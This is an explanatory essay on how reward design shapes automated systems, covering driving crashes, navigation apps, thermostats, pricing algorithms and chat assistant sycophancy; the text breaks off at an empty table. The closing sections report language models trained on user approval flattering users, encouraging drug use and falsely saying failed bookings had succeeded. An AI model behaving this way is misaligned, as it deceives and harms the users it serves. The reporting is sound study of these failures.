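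The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for completing a trip and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these figures alone, a car that completed three of ten trips and hit a vehicle on the other seven would score 75 − 70 = 5, more than a parked car would. The smaller rewards for speed and progress would usually widen the gap. The method also controls risk separately, so the reward alone does not determine how the car drives.

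The same reward deducts 15 points for leaving the road, as much as for hitting a pedestrian and more than for hitting another vehicle. The relative size of penalties matters because a car may learn to swap one failure for another. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) warns that if collisions have a higher cost than leaving the road, a car may drive off the road instead of learning to avoid collisions. Its design therefore gives every unsafe event the same cost. This removes the incentive to swap failures, but it gives briefly driving on the wrong side of an empty road the same cost as a crash.

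In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves, and the weight on collisions varies at random from car to car. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25, while a collision costs

$$C\,(1 + 0.1v),$$

where $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $C$ lies between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, a car with $C = 1$ loses 2 points, or eight waypoints. If $C$ is close to 0, collisions cost almost nothing. This is deliberate, because the researchers wanted a varied population of drivers, and the policy receives the weight as an input. Someone who used such a policy in a real car would still have to choose a value. The researchers followed the reward of an earlier system, Gigaflow, but could not be sure how it treated stop lines because its description contained conflicting claims. Such gaps are one reason for proposals to document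 reward choices.

The trade-off can also depend on the passenger. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a passenger can ask for fast driving, comfortable driving or an emergency stop, and each request selects a different reward. The designers made the collision penalty large enough to outweigh everything else in fast mode. But if fast mode still adds some risk, part of it falls on people outside the car, who cannot choose the mode.

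### Braking late and overlooking pedestrians

A car may drive badly even with sensible penalties if it does not plan far enough ahead. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a car that learns to slam on its brakes just before a stop sign because its planning horizon is too short.

Suppose a car is travelling towards a stop sign at 15 metres per second, about 34 miles per hour. With a planning horizon of two seconds, it starts responding to the sign from 30 metres away and has to decelerate at $15^2/(2 \times 30) = 3.75$ metres per second squared to stop in time. With a horizon of six seconds, it has 90 metres and needs to decelerate at only 1.25 metres per second squared. Stopping late wears out the brakes and may alarm nearby drivers. A very long horizon can also cause problems. Gilbert and colleagues imagine a car that drives well below the speed limit to save fuel, or to prepare for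 a busy junction miles ahead, and infuriates the people behind it.

A penalty also does little good if the system cannot observe the event it penalizes. In an example from Lambert and colleagues, a car's sensors cover only the road surface, which leaves pedestrians responsible for their own safety. The designers could set the penalty for hitting a pedestrian at a billion, but the planner would still get no warning of one about to step off the kerb. These examples are hypothetical. Companies rarely publish the rewards their cars use, so evidence about real cases comes mostly from crash investigations and recall reports, which describe what the software did.

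### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian, classifying her instead as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators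 had encountered such pedestrians.

The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second in such cases, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The company worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. If the maximum braking allowed could still prevent the crash after that second, the software would apply it. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

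Uber tuned the braking delay to balance false alarms against missed hazards. It had some reason to worry about sudden braking, since its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car from behind. The published counts do not show how many of these rear-end collisions followed a false alarm. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the danger.

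A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had braked immediately at full permitted force, instead of waiting one second, the impact speed would have been under 20 miles per hour. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with this limit the car would still have been going at more than 30. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that Uber later removed the delay and quadrupled the build-up limit. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour.

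Perception and prediction seem to have mattered more. When Uber replayed the sensor data through later software in its own simulation, the software recognised the woman and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

The NTSB gave failed supervision as the probable cause. The operator was looking at her phone, and would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact if she had been watching the road. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar could interfere with Uber's, and had not supervised its operators well enough. The bad trade-off removed a safeguard that might have made the crash less severe, but it does not explain the death on its own.

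The victim had never agreed to take part in a test. The NTSB found that she was crossing illegally and was probably impaired by methamphetamine, and it listed both this and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. When Uber began testing there, the state did not require companies to apply to test.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's 2022 recall is a clear case of a deliberate trade-off. A feature in its "Full Self-Driving" beta software let cars roll through four-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. According to Tesla's recall report to NHTSA, cars did this only when the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. The recall covered about 54,000 vehicles. Tesla said it knew of no resulting crashes or injuries, and it removed the feature with a software update.

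The cars did what Tesla had designed them to do, so the fault lay in the objective, meaning what the designers wanted, whether or not the system used a numerical reward. Tesla had put a smoother, quicker trip ahead of the legal duty to stop. Human drivers often do the same, and a complete stop may surprise a driver behind who expects the car to roll. But the requirement to stop protects people whom the driver or the software has failed to notice, so relying on the software to detect them removes much of the benefit.

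Reward functions used in research can also tolerate rolling stops. *CRAFT* penalises a car for exceeding a set speed where it ought to stop, so whoever sets that speed decides how fast the car can roll through without penalty. Owners who used Tesla's beta had opted in and were supposed to supervise it, but it also affected pedestrians and cyclists at junctions who had not agreed to take part.

### Waymo and the school buses

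US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo robotaxi had driven around such a bus (*ODI Resume*, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing.

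In December 2025, Waymo described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus would set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to NTSB. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo had already updated the software by 17 November. Waymo said that none of the incidents involved a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

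The violations continued, and by late January 2026 the Austin district had counted 23 and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the update was complete (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

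The evidence points to more than one possible fault. Waymo met with the Austin district to discuss collecting data on the buses' light patterns, which suggests a problem with perception. Its recall report also mentions features that keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. Such a feature could conflict with the duty to stay stopped for a bus, but the report's mention of these features does not show that they caused any violation.

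At least one incident involved a failure of human supervision. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes it using the NTSB's preliminary findings. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Asking for help was a sensible response to uncertainty, but the wrong answer made that safeguard ineffective. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

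A separate crash that month shows how the trade-off between speed and safety can matter before any hazard is visible. A Waymo car outside a school in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her, and that by its own model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. Even if that is right, driving more slowly past a school at drop-off time would have reduced the danger further, though it would have made the trip longer. Blad reports that NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave in school zones at these times.

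Unlike Waymo's passengers, children getting off a school bus have not chosen to be around its cars. In Austin, the school district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were being picked up and dropped off. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it had done so or planned to. The district repeated its request in January.

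## Many optimisers on one road, power grid or market

A self-driving car whose reward sensibly balances progress against safety can still add to a traffic jam, because its reward does not include the delay it causes other drivers. A similar problem arises when creators compete for places in a ranking, thermostats share a power grid, or shops set prices against each other. Each system can meet its own objective exactly while the group ends up with a result nobody would have chosen.

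### Two roads into town

Suppose 1,000 drivers travel from a suburb into town every morning. Road A always takes 60 minutes. Road B takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it, so it is quick when empty and slow when full. If a share $x$ of the drivers take B, the average trip in minutes is

$$60(1-x) + 60x \cdot x = 60(1 - x + x^2).$$

The average travel time is lowest at $x = 1/2$, when half the drivers take 60 minutes on A and the other half take 30 on B, for an average of 45. But an app that sends every driver the fastest way will put all 1,000 on B, because B stays faster than A until everyone is on it. Every driver then takes 60 minutes.

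The app counts the time a driver saves by switching roads but not the delay she causes others. If she switches from A to B when 800 cars are already there, her trip shortens from 60 minutes to about 48, saving her 12. Each of the other 800 drivers loses only 3.6 seconds, but their combined loss is 48 minutes.

A better reward would fix this. One more car on B delays the others by a total of $60x$ minutes, so the app could add that delay to B's travel time, for a total of $120x$ minutes. It would then rate the two roads as equal at $x = 1/2$. A toll on B worth 30 minutes of a driver's time would have the same effect. The drivers on A gain nothing from the even split on any one day, but if all drivers take turns on the two roads, everyone averages 45 minutes.

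Now suppose two apps have 500 users each, and only one adopts the better reward. The other sends all its users down B. That already puts the best number of drivers on B, so the app with the better reward sends all its own users down A. The average is still 45 minutes, but the drivers on A take 60 minutes every day while those on B take 30. The drivers on A therefore have a strong reason to switch apps, and once 800 drivers use the other app, the average is back up to about 50 minutes. The better reward lasts only if both apps have to use it.

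The economist Arthur Pigou discussed a case like this in 1920. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that selfish routing lengthens the average trip by at most a third when travel times rise linearly with traffic, and this example reaches that limit. The loss can be larger on real roads near capacity, where delays grow faster than linearly.

### Navigation apps and back streets

Los Gatos, California, lies beside Highway 17, which carries traffic from Silicon Valley to the beaches of Santa Cruz. When the highway jams, drivers cut through the town. Gilbert and colleagues attribute the congestion directly to the drivers and indirectly to routing algorithms that predict a short cut which works poorly when many drivers take it. The first driver through town saves time, but the five-hundredth may not, and residents have to live with the congestion in both cases.

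For the July 2016 holiday weekend and the weekend after, Los Gatos closed an on-ramp that thousands of drivers used as a short cut, according to NBC Bay Area's *Los Gatos Officials Blocking Popular Santa Cruz Avenue Shortcut* (2016). The town also asked the app companies for help. It tells residents that the companies did not want to modify their algorithms any further, and that if one app stopped showing the short cuts, another might show them to gain an advantage. The two apps described above have the same problem. In a version of these answers included in its meeting papers, the Town of Los Gatos (2024) also says that the companies had granted some requests.

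*You Can Get There From Here*, an article in Communications of the ACM, gives the clearest local figures for the traffic that navigation apps add. In Newtown, Connecticut, the police chief put normal traffic on Hall Lane, a road barely wide enough for two cars, at 125 to 150 vehicles a day. When an accident blocked the nearby Interstate, the apps sent about 600 drivers down the lane, some of them in heavy trucks and coaches. At least three heavy vehicles got stuck and had to be towed. Some of the drivers might have found the lane without an app, so the increase may overstate the apps' effect, but a coach driver from out of state is unlikely to have known about it.

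Officials in Los Angeles were less sure that the apps were to blame. One said in the Los Angeles Times' *California Commute* (2015) that population growth and a better economy had made traffic worse in general. Waze, which Google owns, said it spread its users over many routes and had seen no data suggesting excessive use of any one residential street. The city's transport department told New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) that cut-through traffic was not new. These statements do not rule out an effect, but complaints about a busy street do not show how busy it would have been without the apps.

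Simulations can make that comparison. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) used real trip patterns from Florence, Milan and Rome and requested routes from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom. They raised the share of drivers following the advice from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random error to mimic imperfect knowledge.

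In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell in all three cities when a moderate share of drivers used an app. At higher adoption, the effect depended on the city and the service. In Rome, the benefit peaked when between 20% and 70% of drivers used a service, and at high adoption four of the six services increased emissions, by 9% in the worst case. In Milan, Google's and TomTom's services still reduced emissions by 19% to 22% at full adoption. TomTom's "eco" routes, which take fuel consumption into account, followed much the same pattern as the other services, so a route that saves fuel for one car may not save fuel when everyone takes it.

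The simulated apps also moved traffic towards main roads. In Florence, the share of emissions on highways and other major roads rose from 18% with no adoption to 36% with full adoption, and the number of road segments in use fell by 12% to 14%. These results don't necessarily contradict the complaints from small towns. The researchers deliberately requested routes for typical traffic, without accidents or roadworks, whereas Hall Lane filled up when there was an accident. A few hundred extra cars can also overwhelm a lane while hardly affecting a city's totals.

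Drivers who use the apps benefit. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) estimated from a simulation of Salt Lake City that users saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their emissions. Where the app changed a driver's route, the savings averaged 12.5% and 3.4%. The researchers worked at Google and based their estimates on light pandemic traffic. They expected savings to grow as congestion returned. They may be right, but the results from Rome suggest that this depends on how many drivers follow the advice.

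### Changing the route score, or the road

Google has since tested something close to the better reward in the two-road example. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment in ten large US cities. In each city, Google chose about a hundred congested road segments and increased the penalty Google Maps gave to routes through them, so that drivers got alternatives with similar travel times on similar kinds of road. For six months, Google applied the change to the whole city on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare days without one group of drivers affecting the other.

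Although fewer than 2% of trips got a different recommendation, speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted segments and by about 0.35% over all the roads affected, including those that received the diverted cars. The overall gain is small, about six seconds on a 30-minute trip, but drivers who never use the app shared in it. These are the company's own results, and they cover speed and fuel, not whether the people living beside the diverted traffic were better off.

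A company with a large share of drivers can take such a step alone, particularly if the detours add little to its users' journeys. Larger detours would bring back the competition problem. One way to avoid that is to put every car under a single operator, which would bear the delays its cars cause each other. Gilbert and colleagues warn that a company running a citywide fleet of automated cars would then decide which harms the public must bear, such as potholes on the roads its software chooses most often.

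Local remedies can move the problem elsewhere. *POTs* (2018) models Leonia, New Jersey, where it normally takes four minutes to drive through town. Waze starts sending drivers through Leonia when the adjoining highway slows to about 31 miles per hour. If the town makes its streets 75% slower, the diversion does not begin until highway speed falls to 19 miles per hour. But the drivers still want to avoid the jam, so they probably go through another town. Newtown made Hall Lane one-way, and according to the police chief, this worked and had not yet affected neighbouring streets.

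Governments have also tried to regulate the apps. A French decree of August 2022 aims to avoid encouraging heavy through traffic on secondary roads, though AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* questions whether it has changed what the apps calculate. A Connecticut bill described by Communications of the ACM would prohibit apps from proposing routes that divert heavy traffic from commuter routes onto local roads. Jane Macfarlane, who directs a smart-cities centre at Berkeley, objects that routing software has to compute routes in real time and cannot do much analysis. But planners could do some of that analysis beforehand. The simulator in *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) models a day of 19 million trips in the San Francisco Bay Area in three minutes.

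A reward for fast trips leaves out the delay a route causes other drivers and the noise, danger and road damage it causes residents. Google's experiment suggests that a better route score can reduce the delay. A rule that binds every app, or a change to the road itself, looks more promising for protecting residents, because they are not the apps' customers and an app that protects them may lose drivers to one that does not.

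### Thermostats on the same schedule

Many smart thermostats save energy in each home by letting it cool overnight and reheating it shortly before the occupants get up. But most people get up at about the same time, so many of these homes reheat at once.

Suppose 1,000 homes have electric heat pumps, and each pump draws 3 kilowatts during half an hour of reheating and 1 kilowatt otherwise. If all the pumps start reheating at six, demand reaches 3,000 kilowatts. If the starts are spread evenly over four half-hour slots, only 250 pumps are reheating at any time and demand peaks at 1,500 kilowatts. The grid needs half the capacity, although some people pay to warm their homes earlier than they need to.

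Zachary Lee and Max Zhang of Cornell University looked for this pattern in data that 2,200 New York State customers of the thermostat company ecobee had agreed to share. Rives (2022), in *Smart thermostats could complicate transition from fossil fuels, study finds*, reports that average energy use rose by 40% around 6:05 in the morning, an hour before daylight. Solar power isn't available at that time, so the grid operator would have to meet the extra demand with a source it can switch on, such as a gas-fired power station.

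In the passage of the paper that Utility Dive quotes, the 40% is how far the average morning peak in the thermostat data exceeds earlier estimates of heating demand, which had ignored the overnight cooling. Lee and Zhang did not compare the same homes before and after they got smart thermostats, and people with ordinary programmable thermostats also turn the heating down at night. So the figure is good evidence that heating demand bunches together in the morning, but weaker evidence of how much of the bunching smart thermostats cause. Zhang said the bunching was not yet a problem for the grid because few homes had heat pumps, but he expected it to become one as more homes installed them.

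The obvious economic remedy is to raise the price when power is scarce, so that each household's bill includes the missing cost. This works while few devices respond to the price. *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?* (2017) illustrates the problem with a simple model. If 1% of appliances avoid the expensive evening hours, the peak falls, but if 10% do, they may create a new peak as soon as the price drops. In a simulation of home heating in *Values of Coordinated Residential Space Heating in Demand Response Provision* (2022), homes that each optimised against the same price chose similar heating times, and total demand swung sharply. When a control system coordinated the homes, the morning peak fell by 26% and the evening peak by 28%.

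Zhang separates two problems that need different remedies. One is pumps switching on at the same instant, which can strain a small local network. Cornell's graduate housing deals with this by giving each pump a random delay. Britain's *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* likewise require electric car charge points, by default, to wait a random time of up to ten minutes. If 100,000 cars, each drawing 7 kilowatts, all started charging when a cheap night rate began, demand would rise by 700 megawatts at once. With the delay, it would rise by about 70 megawatts a minute, which gives the grid time to respond.

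But after ten minutes all the cars are still charging, and a short delay would also do little to reduce a morning peak that lasts an hour or more. Zhang recommends much better insulation for that larger problem. Lee and Zhang also suggest paying customers to spread out their heating, and note that it tends to be windy when heating demand is highest, so wind power could supply some of it.

A thermostat's objective omits the cost of supplying power when everyone else wants it. Charging households for that cost improves the reward, but if every device receives the same price, somebody also has to stagger their responses. A random delay is an easy rule to impose on all devices because it costs each household almost nothing.

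### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Interacting algorithms can do damage quickly. Gilbert and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes and about a trillion dollars of value briefly vanished. They describe trading algorithms feeding off each other's policies. The study they cite, by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, gives a more qualified account, in which a large automated selling programme was under way and the fastest traders did not change their behaviour as prices fell. Each trader was pursuing its own profit and had no reason to consider the harm a disorderly market would cause. Exchanges now use automatic trading halts that bind everyone, because a single trader who stopped to steady the market would lose money.

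Pricing algorithms might do slower and less visible harm. In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published simulations in which two firms repeatedly set prices using Q-learning, an RL algorithm. Each firm's algorithm took as input the prices both firms had charged in the last round, chose one of 15 prices, and received its own firm's profit as its reward. The algorithms could not send each other messages, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

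The researchers measured the outcome as

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_{C}}{\pi_{M} - \pi_{C}},$$

where $\pi$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi_C$ is the profit under ordinary competition and $\pi_M$ is the profit if the two firms acted as a monopoly. Full competition gives 0 and full monopoly gives 1. The algorithms typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9.

The algorithms kept prices high by learning to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one algorithm to undercut the other, its rival cut its price too, and the two then climbed gradually back to the high price. To see why this deters undercutting, suppose each firm earns 10 a week at the high price. A firm that undercuts earns 15 for one week and then 5 for each of the next three while the rival retaliates, which makes 30 over four weeks instead of 40. With a horizon of one week, undercutting would pay. A long horizon might help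 a video app favour a good series, but here it helps firms overcharge.

Several economists doubt that this would happen in real markets. The algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle, or more than 2,300 years at one price change a day. Firms could train them beforehand in a simulation, as Calvano and colleagues point out, but the simulation would have to predict how a rival's unknown software behaves. The effect also weakened with more firms, to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm.

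Other critics question whether the algorithms had learned to collude. Ibrahim Abada, Xavier Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov argue that high prices can arise by mistake, when algorithms stop exploring before finding that a lower price would earn more. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices fell much closer to the competitive level if an algorithm also calculated what it would have earned at prices it had not charged. Customers overpay whether or not the algorithms collude, but the cause matters for the remedy, since this work suggests that some high prices come from the algorithm's design and would disappear with a better one.

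The objection about speed is also somewhat weaker now. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices in simulated markets, and the models reached high prices within a few hundred rounds.

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption when a station suddenly began to change prices more often and respond faster to rivals. In a 2020 working paper, they found that adoption raised profit margins by about 9% on average, but not at stations with no local competitor. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted, and rose by 28% if both did. The rise began about a year after both had adopted.

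Better demand forecasting alone would not easily explain this pattern, because it would also have helped stations without competitors. The delay fits gradual learning. But the researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software and could not inspect it. If both stations in a market bought it from the same supplier, the supplier's design could explain some of the rise without any learning. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise is a little over 2 cents.

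Like any firm's profit, the pricing reward leaves out what customers lose when they pay more. Competition ordinarily protects customers, but the algorithms may have learned to weaken it. Firms are unlikely to add these losses to the reward voluntarily, so the remedy has to be a rule. Writing one is difficult because US law against price-fixing generally requires an agreement, and two algorithms that have each learned from public prices have not agreed to anything in the ordinary sense.

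### RealPage and shared data

In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information, such as the rents tenants actually paid, and that its software used this information to recommend rents to all of them. In January 2025 the government added six large landlords to the case. RealPage denied breaking the law and said that its customers were free to reject its recommendations.

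In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement, which needed a court's approval. RealPage would stop using rivals' non-public data to set current rents, and could train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old. It would also redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a monitor. It would pay no fine and admit no wrongdoing. In a separate class action brought by tenants in a Tennessee court, more than two dozen landlords had agreed by October 2025 to pay over $141 million in total, including $50 million from Greystar, the largest of them. That autumn, New York banned landlords from using such software to coordinate rents, and RealPage sued to block the law.

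Settlements do not establish how much tenants overpaid, but Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim used data on rents and occupancy across US cities to estimate that coordination through pricing software added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment. They also found that landlords with the software responded faster to the market, raising rents in good times and lowering them in bad. Some of the software's effect on rents was therefore ordinary efficiency, and separating that from coordination depends on their model of how landlords would otherwise compete.

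In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, each firm learned separately from public prices. RealPage's customers allegedly gave private data to a common adviser, which is much closer to competitors colluding directly, and existing law already covers that. The proposed settlement follows this distinction by restricting the data and leaving landlords free to maximise revenue. It would not stop independent programs from learning to keep rents high using advertised rents.

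More accurate data would not have protected the tenants either. Better information about rivals' rents makes coordination easier, and the landlords' revenue objective includes the higher rent but not the tenant's loss. A landlord who gave some weight to tenants' costs would earn less than the others, so limiting shared data for every landlord and software supplier is a more realistic remedy than adding those costs to the reward.

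## Chat assistants rewarded for user approval

Developers ask people which of a chat assistant's answers they like, then train the assistant to produce more answers like those. They rely on approval because there is no figure to use as a reward for an answer about a marriage or a rash, whereas a pricing program's reward can be taken from a company's accounts.

### From ratings to a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

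People cannot score every response during training, so developers usually train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict their judgements. In the standard method, raters compare two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, and developers fit the scores $r$ so that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over a candid one 60% of the time. The two scores then differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Developers next adjust the assistant's policy $\pi$ to maximise

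$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy before this stage and the second term penalises drifting away from it. The best policy under this formula multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. If the odds were even to begin with, $\beta = 1$ produces flattery 60% of the time and $\beta = 0.1$ produces it 98% of the time. A narrow majority among raters can therefore decide what nearly every user gets.

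OpenAI combines several reward signals when training its models, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape how a model behaves, much as the weights on replies and likes shape a social media feed.

Raters judge an answer when they read it, often before any harm is apparent. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) gives several reasons why users may approve of a harmful answer. The harm may come later, as with advice to try smoking. The user may not see what the assistant did, for example that a booking failed in the background. People also like to hear that they are right. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people's recorded preferences can favour answers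 that agree with them even when those answers are no more truthful.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Sycophancy* is a chat assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a model exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to look better without improving its answers. The best-documented case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI said the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

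OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, said the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, alongside changes to the use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

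The company had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. But separate tests can miss a combined effect, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, and two changes each shift the total by 0.25 points towards flattery. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores 0.15 points higher. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher, even though the main signal is unchanged.

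The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions before release. None of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable test and trial results, and it released the update.

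The trial on users was a weak check because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users tend to reward flattery, a model that flatters them will do well in both training and the trial.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to test some updates on volunteers first, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and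 offer users a choice of personalities.

This is the company's own early assessment and includes no measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the damage the thumbs data caused. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the explanation but called the use of thumbs-up data risky, according to *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the reward was wrong by the company's standard as well as the user's. That probably helps explain why OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

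### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues had tested what training on user feedback might do several months before the update. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. Over several rounds, they made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The conversations covered four situations:

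- In therapy-style chats, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits and approved if they got it.
- In booking chats, an error prevented the booking, and users tended to disapprove if the assistant mentioned it.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and gave better ratings later if they had tried it and enjoyed it.
- In political chats, users approved of agreement.

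Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The model encouraged drug use and violence, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of what they were considering, and agreed with extreme political views. (Agents that pursue an evaluation score can likewise raise it at the expense of people whose interests the evaluation ignores.)

Most real users would presumably not reward such replies in a therapy-style chat. The researchers therefore repeated that experiment with only 2% of the simulated users open to manipulation and the rest giving sensible feedback. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in the 2% and to behave properly with everyone else.

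A model can earn more reward by treating users differently. If 2% of users reward encouragement to drink and the other 98% punish it, a model that has to treat everyone alike scores best by discouraging drinking. A model that can distinguish the two groups scores higher by encouraging the 2% and discouraging the rest. In the main version of the experiment, the background text described vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent, which made them easy to recognise, but the result held without that description.

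The remedies worked only in part. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data improved scores on public safety tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy-style chats, even when those examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. The tests were also poor at detecting the problem. In the experiment with 2% vulnerable users, the trained model scored no differently from the original on sycophancy and toxicity.

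The researchers also had another language model screen out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking chats it changed the form of the deception. The assistant stopped claiming that the booking had succeeded and started discouraging users from travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Fixing a reward can thus replace one bias with another (see the section on testing and replacing rewards).

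No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that the feedback in the advice chats was unrealistic. They saw similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can lead a model to single out a minority of users, and that average test scores can miss this. It does not show how many real users give this kind of feedback, or whether any company has trained a model to exploit them.

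### What sycophancy does to people

The largest studies of harm concern personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

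They then ran three experiments in which people received a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. The table shows the estimated effect of the affirming reply, measured on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
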